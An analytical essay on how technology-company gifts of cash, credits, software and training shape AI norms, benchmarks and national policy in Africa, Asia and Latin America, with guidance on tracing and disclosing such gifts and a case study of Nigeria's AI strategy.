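# How technology-company philanthropy shapes AI norms and standards in the Global South

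## What technology companies give, and how a gift can become a rule

Technology companies, their charitable arms and their founders' foundations pay for AI datasets, software, research, training and policy advice across the Global South. "Global South" is shorthand for widely differing regions: Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Givers usually present the money as help for people the market would serve last. Critics worry that it also spreads the givers' ideas about how to collect data, which tools to use and what governments should regulate. A ministry, university or regulator offered this support has to judge both the help and the ideas that come with it.

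South Africa's Department of Employment and Labour has just accepted a gift from the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to ITWeb's *Huawei SA, labour dept sign AI skills deal* (2026), the two signed a two-year memorandum to train senior civil servants and the public in AI. Huawei may supply learning materials and experts. The department may contribute "policy and labour-market insight" and coordinate with other interested parties. Its acting director-general, Jacky Molisane, called the memorandum a basis for "policy dialogue and practical cooperation".

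The department has good reason to accept Huawei's free training. Officials who will have to deal with AI at work need to understand it, and Huawei has already trained 124 other public employees in AI this year. But Huawei also sells to governments. In July, according to a Huawei release (2026), its regional vice-president for enterprise sales told a government summit in Johannesburg that public services must rest on "trusted AI", by which he meant data localisation, end-to-end security and deep local partnerships. Those are reasonable things to want, but this definition of trust comes from a seller, and officials who learn it in a classroom may later write it into a tender. So the department also needs to settle who writes the syllabus, whether a rival supplier or a critic teaches any of it, and how much "policy insight" Huawei gets in return.

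### Who gives, and what they give

Huawei is acting there in its own name. Many companies also give through a corporate foundation or charitable arm, such as Google.org. Vota (2026) reports in *Apply Now* that the Atlassian Foundation, the charitable arm of an Australian software maker, will spend 8 million dollars over two years on learners from under-resourced communities. Both kinds of gift count as corporate giving.

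A founder's foundation gets its endowment from someone who grew rich from a technology company, but it is legally separate from that company. The Gates Foundation is the largest example in this field. Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, but Microsoft does not run the foundation, and the foundation's grants do not appear in Microsoft's accounts. A legally separate foundation can still favor technology. Gates has pledged that "all of our work" will "take full advantage of AI", according to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report.

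In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years. Pooling reduces any one donor's influence but makes it harder for a grantee to say whose money it is spending.

One package can involve several of these. In November 2026, *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kinoti, 2026) announced that Google, Google.org, the Gates Foundation and Fab AI would bring teaching tools to Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. The tools run on Gemma, Google's family of open models. A school with a question about its pupils' data would first have to work out which of the four partners can answer it.

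Cash is the simplest gift and gives the recipient the most freedom in how to use it. *Meta Announces $700,000 AI Grant and Learning Hub Covering Four African Countries* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Meta's latest grant programme, which offers 700,000 dollars to startups and developers in seven countries. The 200 million dollar partnership between the AI developer Anthropic and the Gates Foundation includes usage credits, which are prepaid access to a company's cloud or AI model and can be spent only with that company. Companies also give software, such as the Gemma models, and staff time, such as that of Huawei's experts. Credits, software and staff time are in-kind gifts, and the giver sets their value. Credits with a list price of a million dollars may cost the company far less to provide, and a laboratory cannot use them to pay salaries.

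Commissioned work is research, training or drafting that a company pays an organisation to produce to an agreed brief. Google.org's 1.1 million dollar training programme for African universities comes close to this. allAfrica's *Fate Foundation, Aims to Implement $1.1m Google.Org Ai Upskilling Programme* (2026) describes how a Nigerian nonprofit and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences deliver it at ten universities in Nigeria. The people who teach and attend are local, but the funder sets the brief, or at least approves it.

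### Where philanthropy ends

Press releases tend to mix gifts with other spending, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what the giver gets in return.

An investor gets an asset or a share of the returns. Microsoft is investing 297 million dollars in its AI business in South Africa. Its 1 million dollars for training Nigerians in AI is a gift, even though the company expected the Nigerian AI market to grow 27% a year. Onukwue (2025), in *Google raises African AI bet as Big Tech looks to continent*, reports both amounts, along with a 37 million dollar Google "investment" that is mostly grants. Microsoft's billion-dollar plan in Kenya may combine the two. According to TechCabal's *How foreign governments and Big Tech are racing to shape Africa's AI*, the company will build a data centre and develop models in local languages. The data centre is an investment, but the language work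 might be a gift, depending on who may use the models and at what price.

Companies use sales promotions to win future customers. Google is offering students in 27 African countries, up from six, a free year of Google AI Plus, a subscription it normally sells (Whitehead, 2026, *Google Extends Free Student AI Offer From Six African Countries to 27*). The offer helps students who cannot afford the subscription, but a benefit that ends after twelve months looks more like a trial than a donation, and universities should be cautious about building coursework around it.

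Training for officials can come close to lobbying, which aims to influence a decision. In November 2026, Huawei and a government agency, the Smart Zambia Institute, launched a training programme for Zambian officials. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026), the syllabus runs from prompt engineering to AI-powered data centres and the national AI strategy. Explaining how a language model works is training, but it becomes hard to distinguish training from lobbying when a supplier discusses national strategy with the people who carry it out.

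Taxes fund government aid, which serves a state's foreign policy. Japan's promise to train 30,000 African AI experts in three years is a clear example. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* describes the United States' Tech Corps as a Peace Corps initiative that will send volunteers to promote American technology in countries that join the Trump administration's AI export programme. This case is less clear because private companies stand to gain the customers, but it is still aid because the state is the giver.

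### What counts as a rule

Few gifts lead directly to a law. Most of the influence people worry about works through less formal channels, and it helps to distinguish between them.

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how to build or use AI. One example is the expectation that people agree before their voices go into a speech dataset. The Gates Foundation put this expectation in writing in September 2026 in a joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. It calls for gathering language data with consent, opening non-proprietary data to every builder and setting benchmarks that model-makers will use. The commitment had 60 initial signatories, according to the foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

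A formal standard is a technical rule that a recognised standards body has adopted. The usual example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Certification under it covers processes and paperwork and does not assess how any particular system behaves.

People follow a de facto standard because it is in general use, not because such a body issued it. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, compared the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software across groups of people. Three separate teams of researchers in India later adapted its method to audit commercial face and speech services, though nobody had told them to.

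A data practice is what a team does when it collects, labels, stores or shares data, such as removing farmers' names from crop records before publishing them. It may differ from the norm the team professes. A policy agenda is the ordered list of problems a government is working on. If a digital ministry spends its year on AI skills and never gets to liability for AI errors, liability is not on its agenda, even if it is in the ministry's strategy document.

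### Five routes from gift to rule

The first way a gift can become a rule is through a dataset's licence. Whoever releases the data decides who may use it, whether they may sell what they build with it, and what they owe the people who supplied it. Google, for instance, released WAXAL, an open dataset for African speech technology, while working with African universities. If most developers start from such a dataset, its terms become the rules the whole field works under, without a vote by any legislature.

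Free software gains influence by becoming the default. People learn one tool, write code and teaching notes around it, and then hire others who know it. The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are free to download, and Microsoft estimates that Africans use them at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to promotion by DeepSeek and partners such as Huawei. Microsoft competes with both companies, so its explanation deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Courses can become defaults too. The Nigerian partner in Google.org's training programme wants to reach more than 30,000 students and eventually make the grant-funded advanced AI curriculum part of ordinary teaching.

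A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers improve what it scores. If a Hausa benchmark contains only clean, formal speech, a model can get the top score and still fail a market trader on a bad phone line, so it matters who writes the benchmark. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the Gates language coalition includes Anthropic and Google, whose models the new benchmarks would presumably score. Including them makes sense because a benchmark that no developer uses changes nothing, but their stake in the scores is a good reason to have other people write the benchmarks.

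A company's advice can become policy text when a short-staffed ministry has a strategy to draft. The company may lend an expert or pay a consultant, and some of the wording that person suggests may stay in the final version. TechCabal makes the stronger claim that foreign governments and corporations are already driving regulatory frameworks in Africa, but it does not name a framework. To show that a company's wording ended up in a policy, a researcher would need the drafts.

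The last route is the choice of which research questions to fund. Of the billion dollars that the Gates Foundation plans to spend on AI over two years, roughly 40% will go to education, 40% to health, 10% to agriculture and 10% to shared resources such as language datasets, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Pollard observes that the foundation focuses more on spreading the technology's benefits than on funding safeguards. A researcher who wants to study whether schools should use AI tutoring tools at all may have a harder time finding a funder than one who wants to build them.

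*AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (Iazzolino and Stremlau, 2024) makes a general version of this complaint. It argues that large technology companies use the "AI for social good" movement to bring technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones, into development policy and scholarship. Gates argues that the market will deliver the best tools first to those who can pay, so somebody has to fund access for everyone else. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because much depends on what the researcher or ministry would have done without the money. A grant that pulls a good linguist away from a problem her own country had ranked higher has shifted the agenda, but the complaint is much weaker if there would otherwise have been no research.

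### How much money there is

Nobody has a good total for what technology companies give. The figure in circulation comes from *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which puts dedicated funding for AI in development at 350 to 600 million dollars a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. The paper does not explain its method or list the institutions, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. It also combines philanthropies with development agencies and banks, so it cannot show how much technology companies give.

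Even on that reading, the estimate may already be too low. The Gates Foundation's billion is about 500 million dollars a year, which alone would nearly fill the range. But part of that money will go to American classrooms and to drug and vaccine discovery, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow, but he told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

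In the largest countries, the gifts look small next to public spending. India has approved about 1.25 billion dollars for its national AI mission. Brazil's plan commits about 4.25 billion through 2028, which is more per year than the whole estimate for AI in development. These budgets cover entire national programmes, and only part of the money goes to research. Brazil's plan allots less than half of one percent to oversight and governance, or at most about 21 million dollars over the life of the plan. A donor with a few million dollars would therefore be a major source of funds for checking whether AI systems work in Brazil, even though that amount is tiny compared with the country's total AI spending.

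Some givers are based in the South. In India, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has funded a centre at AI4Bharat, a language-technology group at IIT Madras. Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Cassava Technologies, is prominent in African AI, but his roughly $720 million plan to build data centres with the American chip designer Nvidia is a commercial investment rather than a gift. A local founder may know local needs better than a foundation in Seattle does, but he may also have more business with his own government, so a recipient should ask him the same questions.

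Chinese giving is even harder to total, because the companies report how many people they train, while American givers report dollars. Huawei says its ICT Academy has worked with over 3,500 colleges and universities in more than 110 countries and regions to train more than 1.8 million students, and that it added 13 AI-related courses in 2025. Its Seeds for the Future programme has reached over 19,000 students since 2008, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Huawei focuses on talent development to strengthen Nepal's digital future* (2026). IT-Online reports that Skills on Wheels, a mobile classroom programme, has trained more than 130,000 people in 21 countries since 2019. In Kenya, the ICT Academy has taught more than 12,000 young people in a decade, and Huawei also trains public-sector workers in AI and cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *Huawei promotes market-ready digital skills for Kenyan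 youth* (2026).

These totals are worldwide, except for Kenya's, and they come from the company. A head count does not distinguish an afternoon in a converted truck from a year of university teaching, and it does not show the monetary value of either.

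## Finding out what was given and what is disclosed

American companies usually put a dollar figure on their gifts, but the figure can be almost as hard to interpret as a head count. In July 2025 Google announced $37 million in support for AI in Africa. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* breaks the total down: $25 million for food security, $7 million for AI education and online safety in four countries, $3 million for the Masakhane African Languages AI Hub, and $1 million each for two South African institutes, AfriDSAI at the University of Pretoria and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits). Google called the total "cumulative contributions", including money it had already committed but not announced.

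Anyone who has to accept, audit or report on part of such a package should first identify the legal giver, then separate cash from in-kind gifts, separate new money from old, look for an intermediary, find the recipient's own record and finally obtain the agreement. It helps to keep to this order because, for instance, the giver's legal form determines which public records exist, and it is hard to request an agreement without knowing who signed it.

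### The legal giver

Press releases tend to use a brand name, which may refer to an operating company, a separately incorporated foundation or a fund that another charity controls. Wits University's *Google.org backs the Wits MIND Institute with US$1M boost* (2025) names Google.org as the donor, while The Citizen's *Google donates $1 million to the University of Pretoria* names Google. The difference may be a reporter's shorthand, or two different bodies may have paid.

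The recipient should ask for the giver's registered name, country and registration number, and the name of the person who will sign. A ministry may have to treat a gift from a supplier differently from a gift from a charity, so it needs these details before accepting anything. If the company's programme manager cannot supply a registered name, either the arrangement is not final or the money will come through someone else. Where one announcement names several givers, as Kinoti's does for the Gemma teaching tools, the recipient should ask separately who provides the money, the software and the training.

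### Cash, credits and staff time

The five priced items in Google's package add up to exactly $37 million. The same announcement also promised 100,000 Google Career Certificate scholarships in Ghana, an AI Community Center in Accra and a fund for more than 100 startups, so the total cannot include any of these. It is to Google's credit that it left them out, since the scholarships alone would have added $10 million even at a nominal $100 each. Some press coverage did not keep them separate. iAfrica, for example, included the scholarships in the $7 million for education, which makes it look as if Google had spent that money on its own certificates.

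The items with a stated value may still include more than cash. CGIAR, a global agricultural research partnership, joined the food-security programme in March 2026. CGIAR (2026) says it will receive Google's expertise in building AI systems and access to advanced tools for large datasets, but gives no amount. Google's *AI and robotics training coming to African classrooms* (2025) promises "$1 million in funding and AI expertise" for a separate schools programme, which could be almost any mix of the two.

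A recipient should ask for a schedule that lists cash, credits, software licences and staff days on separate lines, each with a unit price and an expiry date. If the donor can supply only a total, the recipient should budget only the cash it has been promised in writing.

Credits need the most care. Suppose a company gives a university cloud credits with a face value of 1,000,000 dollars. The university uses 60% of them before they expire, and the company spends 30 cents to supply computing that it sells for a dollar. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with real ones:

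cost to the company = 1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 180,000 dollars

The value to the university is a third number, the amount it would otherwise have spent on the same work. If renting enough computing elsewhere would have cost 250,000 dollars, the credits saved it that much. The company can truthfully announce a million dollars while the university truthfully records 250,000. The gap between price and cost narrows when chips are scarce, because the company then gives up sales to paying customers. An auditor can avoid the argument about cost by recording how many credits the recipient used and what it would have paid for the same work.

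### New money and old

The word "cumulative" is a reason to check when Google committed each part. Google was already running the food-security programme before it announced the Africa package. Four months earlier, *New AI Collaboratives to take action on wildfires and food insecurity* (Yeh, 2025) presented the programme as a worldwide effort that ten organisations had joined. In July, Google included it in the Africa package, and the press-release text carried by IT-Online referred to food systems "across Africa".

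The programme's current membership is global. Google.org's page *AI Collaboratives* shows the logos of 16 food-security collaborators, among them the World Bank, the Washington think tank CSIS, the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI and the University of Cape Town. Some of the members based elsewhere do work in Africa, so the money may well benefit African farmers. But only the other 12 million dollars of the package is clearly for African institutions and programmes. Anyone who reports 37 million "for Africa" is counting the whole budget of a global programme. (A search for the amount alone can also mislead, since Stephanie Beasley of the development news site Devex reported on another 25 million dollar Google round for AI projects.)

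The 7 million dollars for education is harder to trace, because Google and its partners have since announced all or part of it at least four times. Google's *A New Blueprint to empower Africa's next generation of AI builders* describes "activating" a 7.5 million dollar commitment through the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian nonprofit, the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), JA Africa and the CyberSafe Foundation. FATE Foundation (2025) announced 4 million dollars for a joint programme with AIMS. In *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, Balogun, Google's director for West Africa, announced a "new" 2.1 million dollars for Nigeria, which THISDAY (2025) reported as 3 billion naira. Four of the five recipients were the organisations named in *A New Blueprint*. The 1.1 million dollar Nigerian programme that allAfrica covered is apparently Nigeria's share of the 4 million.

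Adding all of these to the original 7 million gives 21.7 million dollars. The real amount is probably closer to 7.5 million, because the smaller sums fit inside it, though none of the announcements reconciles them. Some of the Nigerian money may be additional, since the fifth recipient, the African Technology Forum, is not listed among the partners in the 7.5 million dollar commitment.

The same difficulty arises with Google's larger totals. In July 2026 the company's senior vice-president James Manyika told a Johannesburg audience that it had exceeded its five-year, billion-dollar pledge for Africa's digital transformation ahead of schedule (Gibson 2026, *Google unveils new African investments*). A researcher should check whether that total already includes the 37 million before adding the two together.

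For each sum, the giver should be able to say when it decided to give the money, what period the money covers, and which earlier announcements, if any, included it. Until the giver does, it is safest to assume that the money is not new.

### The intermediary

Gifts often pass through another organisation before reaching the people who do the work. In January 2024, according to WFP Innovation Accelerator's *Google.org grants US$2.8 million to World Food Program USA* (2024), Google.org supported a United Nations food programme through a charity in Washington. A search for grants to the UN body would miss this grant. The headline of Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria gets ₦2.8 billion Google grant to advance AI talent development* suggests a gift to the state, and a federal ministry announced the grant, but the money went to a nonprofit, Data Science Nigeria.

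With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to the charity that runs the fund and then recommends who should receive it, but the charity owns the money and makes the grant. Google's *Information for Donors* describes such an arrangement for donations that Google collects from the public. A charity called For Good has "exclusive legal control" and distributes the money according to Google's recommendations. Companies can also put money into pooled funds at the Tides Foundation, an American charity that specialises in managing other people's giving. Tides' *Corporate Giving* says that an advisory committee recommends grants from these funds and Tides makes the final decision.

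Giving through an intermediary can be useful, because the intermediary may have local staff and can check small grantees that a company would not have time to visit. The recipient still needs to know who holds the money, what fee the intermediary takes, and whether the original donor can redirect or stop the grant. If the intermediary will not name the source of the money, the recipient cannot check for a conflict of interest and should think seriously about refusing the grant.

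### The recipient's own record

A recipient's records may show how much of an announced gift arrived. Recipients have so far confirmed at least 8 million of the 37 million dollars in Google's package: 4 million at FATE and AIMS together, 1 million at each of the two South African institutes, and 2 million at the Crop Trust, an organisation in Bonn that helps seed banks conserve crop diversity. Crop Trust (2026) says its share will help ten national genebanks in the Global South digitise their collections and will pay for a study of an early-warning system for lost crop varieties.

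Most of these statements describe awards, which a giver may pay in instalments over several years. Only Pretoria's million clearly counts as money received. Other members of the food-security programme have been vaguer. NASA Harvest, a crop-monitoring consortium led by the University of Maryland, confirmed that Google.org would fund it but gave no figure (NASA Harvest, 2025). Sources also name different recipients for the 3 million dollar language grant. Google names the Masakhane hub, whereas The Citizen's *Google announces $37 million in cumulative funding to advance AI in Africa* names the Masakhane Research Foundation, so an auditor would want the foundation's accounts and any agreement between it and the hub.

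A good recipient record also gives the purpose of the grant. Wits calls its million "core funding", meaning money for the institute itself, and says it will mainly support training and networking. According to IT-Online, Pretoria's million will pay for fellowships for master's, doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, among other things. Older pages can show earlier grants. University of Pretoria's *Google grants UP over R1 million in research grants* records three Google grants, worth 65,000 dollars in total, that came before the million.

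The university training programme has the best-documented delivery. AIMS South Africa's *An AI curriculum, taught by Africa's own lecturers* sets a target of 30 universities by 2028 and dates the pilot workshop to June 2026. The Nigerian launch followed in August. According to Whitehead (2026), in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, lecturers from five of the ten South African universities that AIMS plans to include had begun by November. FATE's 4 million dollars comes to about 130 dollars for each student it hopes to reach. A university can compare that figure with its own teaching costs to estimate how much it will have to pay itself.

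Readers should also check who evaluates the work. The research organisation IDinsight writes that Google.org wants to know whether its collaborative model improves outcomes for the communities involved. IDinsight's logo is on the programme's list of collaborators, so readers of its findings should ask who paid for the research and whether IDinsight was free to publish it.

If a recipient has no record of a grant, it may have been delayed, renamed or paid to a different legal body. A journalist should ask the finance office before concluding that the company never paid.

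### The agreement

Only the grant agreement shows what each side owes the other. Under the AIMS programme, each university signs a subgrant agreement with the FATE Foundation and later reports on delivery and outcomes. A university council should read that agreement and also ask FATE for the terms it accepted from Google.org, because conditions in a grant agreement often reappear in the subgrants made under it. The council should request the budget, the reporting template and any later amendments at the same time.

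Outsiders may be able to request documents from public bodies under an access-to-information law. Nigeria's law gives a public institution seven days to answer, and Brazil's gives 20 days with a possible extension of ten. South Africa's law is unusually broad, covering public universities such as Pretoria and Wits, as well as private organisations if the requester needs a document to exercise or protect a right. These laws usually protect trade secrets and some commercial information, so a refusal may be legitimate. But a public body can nearly always black out the sensitive parts and still release the parties, dates, total and purpose. One that refuses even those details may have signed a confidentiality clause that it should not have accepted, or it may have nothing in writing.

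### Public records and their gaps

The most detailed public record in the United States is Form 990-PF, the annual tax return of a private foundation. It lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant the foundation paid, as well as the sums it approved for later years. Many founders' foundations file it, including that of Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The Sergey Brin Family Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 is marked "Open to Public Inspection".

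Several websites compile these returns, which saves time but can introduce gaps. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by The Chris and Melody Malachowsky Family Foundation* (2026) counts 518 grants worth 16.8 million dollars from the foundation of an Nvidia co-founder in the tax years 2020 to 2024. But it draws on only four filings and has none for 2021, so the five-year total is probably higher. The returns are also slow to appear, because a foundation that uses the calendar year and takes the usual extension can file as late as mid-November of the following year. A grant from July 2025 might have become visible only last month.

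The charities that run donor-advised funds file a different return, Form 990, which is much less helpful here. One such charity, Tides Foundation (2025), reported 442.5 million dollars in grants for 2024. The public version of the form does not link donors to specific grants, and for grants abroad it generally gives the region but not the recipient's name. A company could therefore fund an African laboratory this way without either being named in the return.

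The Gates Foundation goes further than the tax return requires and publishes a searchable database. One entry, the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025), shows a commitment of 350,000 dollars over 25 months to a London-based organisation that advises governments. The grant is meant to strengthen the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute so that it can lead the country's AI work and host health projects. An Ethiopian journalist could start asking questions based on this entry, but would need some luck to find it, because Ethiopia and AI appear only in the description of the purpose. The location is given as London, the region as "Africa", and the topic as "Global Health and Development Public Awareness and Analysis". The entry does not show how much the foundation has paid, what the consultants will produce or whether the Ethiopian institute agreed to the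 plan.

Companies publish lists too, but they choose the scope. Google lists organisations that receive substantial contributions from its American public policy team. The list includes some groups with international work, such as Access Now, but a Google.org grant to a Kenyan university would fall outside it. India is an important exception to this voluntary disclosure, because its company law requires large firms, including the Indian subsidiaries of foreign companies, to spend a share of their profits on social projects and report the spending. Under government guidance, firms cannot count gifts in kind towards the total.

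Aid databases cover some of the giving that other sources miss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects figures from donor governments and some large foundations, including the Gates Foundation. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) provides a common format for governments, charities and foundations to publish individual projects. Both were designed for aid agencies, and companies have no general duty to report to either.

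A company's direct gifts therefore mostly escape the public record, and its credits escape it almost entirely:

| Record | Does a company's direct grant appear? | Do its credits appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990-PF | No, only grants from a private foundation | No |
| Form 990 of an intermediary | Only as the intermediary's own grant | Rarely |
| Gates Foundation database | No | No, even where a company is a partner |
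| Company lists | If the company chooses to include it | Rarely, and at the company's own price |
| Indian company reports | Yes, for firms above the legal threshold | Not as part of the required spending |
| OECD and IATI data | Only if one of the parties reports it | Rarely |
| Access-to-information request | Yes, if a public body holds the papers | Yes, if a public body holds the papers |

### What recipients can disclose themselves

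Recipients can fill many of these gaps without waiting for a law. For example, 17 news organisations disclosed their own financial ties to technology companies when they investigated how those companies lobby governments. The investigation, led by the Latin American centre for investigative journalism CLIP and the Brazilian newsroom Agência Pública, documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions. Agência Pública's *Big Tech's Invisible Hand* explains that the outlets published a collective notice because they wanted to make the companies' influence visible. The notice, which CLIP hosts, covers grants, other funding and licensing deals from the past five years.

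Eight of the outlets declared support from technology companies. Agência Pública lists six grants from Google and Facebook, worth $350,000 in total, with the year and purpose of each. CLIP received $150,000 from Google in 2020, which it says was 70% of the project's budget. The percentage is more useful than the amount because it shows how far the project depended on the company. South Africa's Daily Maverick names an intermediary, LSE Enterprise, for a Google-funded research project worth $250,000, but it is not clear whether the newsroom received the full amount.

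Each outlet wrote its own entry in the notice, and the level of detail varies. El Surti in Paraguay, Tempo in Indonesia and Crikey in Australia describe their funding without giving amounts. The notice is still better than what most universities and ministries publish, and a grant office could copy it in perhaps a day. An improved version would give the giver's registered name, the amount, the dates, the purpose, any intermediary, the value of in-kind items and the share of the recipient's annual budget.

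The case for publishing all this is strong because it lets readers judge a newsroom's work with the funding in mind, rivals check whether a university's claims are complete, and researchers add up the totals. The newsroom project also shows that people who have taken a company's money can later investigate it, although outsiders cannot tell which stories they decided not to pursue.

Disclosure has less effect on the relationship itself. If Google had withdrawn from CLIP's project, CLIP would have had to replace 70% of the budget, whether or not readers knew about the grant. Disclosure can even do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers disclosed their interest, they exaggerated more, and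 the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Estimating the value of coins is very different from writing a national AI strategy, but a ministry that discloses who funds a consultant should still get a second opinion on the consultant's advice.

Some recipients also have good reason not to publish a list of their grants, because it can put staff at risk in countries where the government harasses organisations with foreign funding. These recipients can instead give the full details to an auditor or a trusted regulator and publish only totals by type of giver. The company can agree to this in the grant agreement.

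## How to test whether a gift changed a rule

Even if a ministry publishes every detail of a gift, citizens will not know whether the gift changed anything. Critics of company philanthropy think gifts often do change things. They worry about capture, where a public body or researcher regularly serves a funder's interest over its own mandate. A single clause that suits a donor does not establish capture, because it may simply be a good clause.

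### The argument for capture

Critics argue that companies fund work where they have interests, and that recipients come to depend on the money. They say recipients then avoid conflict with the funder, so the rules they help to write drift towards what the funder wants. Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next.

Scholars have documented the companies' interests best. In *Giving by Taking Away* (2021), João Magalhães and Nick Couldry studied the publicity and patent applications behind "social good" projects at large technology companies and concluded that the companies were redefining social good as something that runs on data and makes a profit. Their article builds on the theory of data colonialism in Couldry and Ulises Mejias's *The Costs of Connection* (2019), which holds that companies now appropriate the data of everyday life much as colonial powers appropriated land.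 Under this theory, a free health app that collects patients' records would be appropriating their data while providing a service.

This work explains why a company might want to give, but it does not measure what a ministry does after accepting a gift. A company's commercial interest in a gift is also weak evidence that the gift does harm. For example, Google and Nigerians both gain if more Nigerians learn to use AI. Some gifts, such as Google.org's grant for seed banks, seem to serve little commercial interest.

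There is good evidence that recipients depend on outside money. The draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE), reports that Nigeria spends about 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, against a global average of 2.2%, and that offshore sources provide 80% of the investment in its 101 tech hubs. Chinasa T. Okolo, who studies AI policy in Africa, concedes that technology-company funding is often the main reliable source of money for African AI research. Her point supports the critics, since a researcher with one reliable funder cannot easily walk away, but it also means that researchers lose more by refusing the money. Not all foreign money comes from companies, however. The same draft mentions a 20 million dollar AI research programme paid for by Canadian and Swedish public agencies,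 and a laboratory with several funders can risk displeasing one of them.

The claim that dependent recipients avoid conflict is harder to test, because funders choose whom to fund. Suppose 100 academics work on AI policy and 30 of them already favour light regulation. A company funds 20 of those 30. A later survey finds that all 20 funded academics favour light regulation, compared with 10 of the other 80. Nobody changed their mind, but the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the funding. Studies of funded academics face this problem, so researchers need to know what the recipients thought before the grant.

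Selection can still affect policy by changing who gets heard, even if the company changes no one's beliefs. The 20 funded academics now have assistants, travel budgets and time to answer a ministry's consultation, which the other 80 may lack.

Some recipients do not avoid conflict with their funders. CLIP helped lead the investigation into technology lobbying after taking Google's money. *Decolonial AI* (2020), a well-known application of the colonial critique to AI, had three authors, two of whom worked at Google's laboratory DeepMind. Such cases cannot show how often money silences people.

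Funders do not all want the same rules. Huawei's sales executive in Johannesburg included data localisation, a requirement to keep data inside the country, in his definition of trusted AI. Google advises governments to move to the cloud, and strict localisation would make it harder for a foreign company to supply cloud services. A ministry that accepts gifts from both companies cannot move closer to both their positions on the same clause. It must also answer to voters, local firms and other ministries.

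### Four levels of evidence

Claims of influence get muddled because people use "influence" for very different findings. Separating it into four levels makes the claims clearer: presence, contribution, uptake and effect. These levels could be applied, for example, to a clause directing ministries to rent cloud services before they consider buying their own servers.

Presence means that the funder took part. Attendance lists, official diaries, sponsors' acknowledgements and annexes of contributors can all establish it. Much public criticism stops at presence because sponsorship is easy to document. But a logo on a conference banner shows only that the company paid for something, which may have been catering, and its staff may never have read the draft.

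Contribution means the funder supplied content, such as a written submission, a set of slides or a model clause. The best proof is the document itself, with a date and a name. Tracked changes and a consultant's terms of reference are also good evidence. An Ethiopian journalist, for example, might request the terms of reference for the Tony Blair Institute's Gates-funded work.

Uptake means that the contributed content appears in the rule. To establish it, a researcher compares the drafts from before and after the contribution and looks for distinctive wording. Nearly every AI strategy promises fairness, transparency and accountability, because UNESCO and the OECD recommend them, so a company's submission and a ministry's draft that both contain those words may have a common source. An unusual definition, a specific number or a typing error that appears in both is much stronger evidence. The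 researcher should also look for deletions, because a company that persuades a ministry to drop a liability clause may add no wording of its own.

Effect means that the rule would have been different without the gift. This is the hardest level to establish, because nobody can observe what the ministry would otherwise have done. Useful evidence includes earlier policies, minutes that record the rejected options, and interviews with the officials who drafted the rule. If the ministry had already promised the cloud clause five years earlier, the company may have supplied the final wording without changing the substance of the rule. A similar country that received no gift is a useful comparison, although it will differ in other ways too.

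A gift may also change a rule for the better. For example, a company's engineer may point out that a definition of AI would accidentally cover spreadsheets, and everyone is better off when the ministry fixes it. To show capture, a critic must also show that such changes repeatedly served the funder at the expense of the ministry's mandate.

Two mistakes are especially common. One is to treat a grant as the cause of a policy that came before it. The hope of a grant can influence an official, but that claim needs its own evidence. The other mistake is to count only the company's successes. If a company made twenty proposals and the ministry adopted two, the analysis should include the other eighteen.

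### Nigeria's national AI strategy

Nigeria's strategy is a good test because its history includes company sponsors, company staff and company text. In April 2024, FMCIDE held a four-day workshop at which more than 120 people worked on a first draft. FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) lists among the supporters Google, Meta, Microsoft and Luminate, a foundation established by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, as well as UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and several Nigerian agencies. The release gives no amounts, so a supporter may have given cash, staff time or something else.

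The September 2025 version of the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), ends with a list of contributors. Of the 151 entries, Huawei has seven, Meta and Microsoft five each, Amazon three and Google two, for a total of 22, or about 15%. Google was a named supporter of the workshop but has the fewest entries of the five. Huawei and Amazon were not named as supporters, so companies apparently did not have to sponsor the workshop to take part in the consultation.

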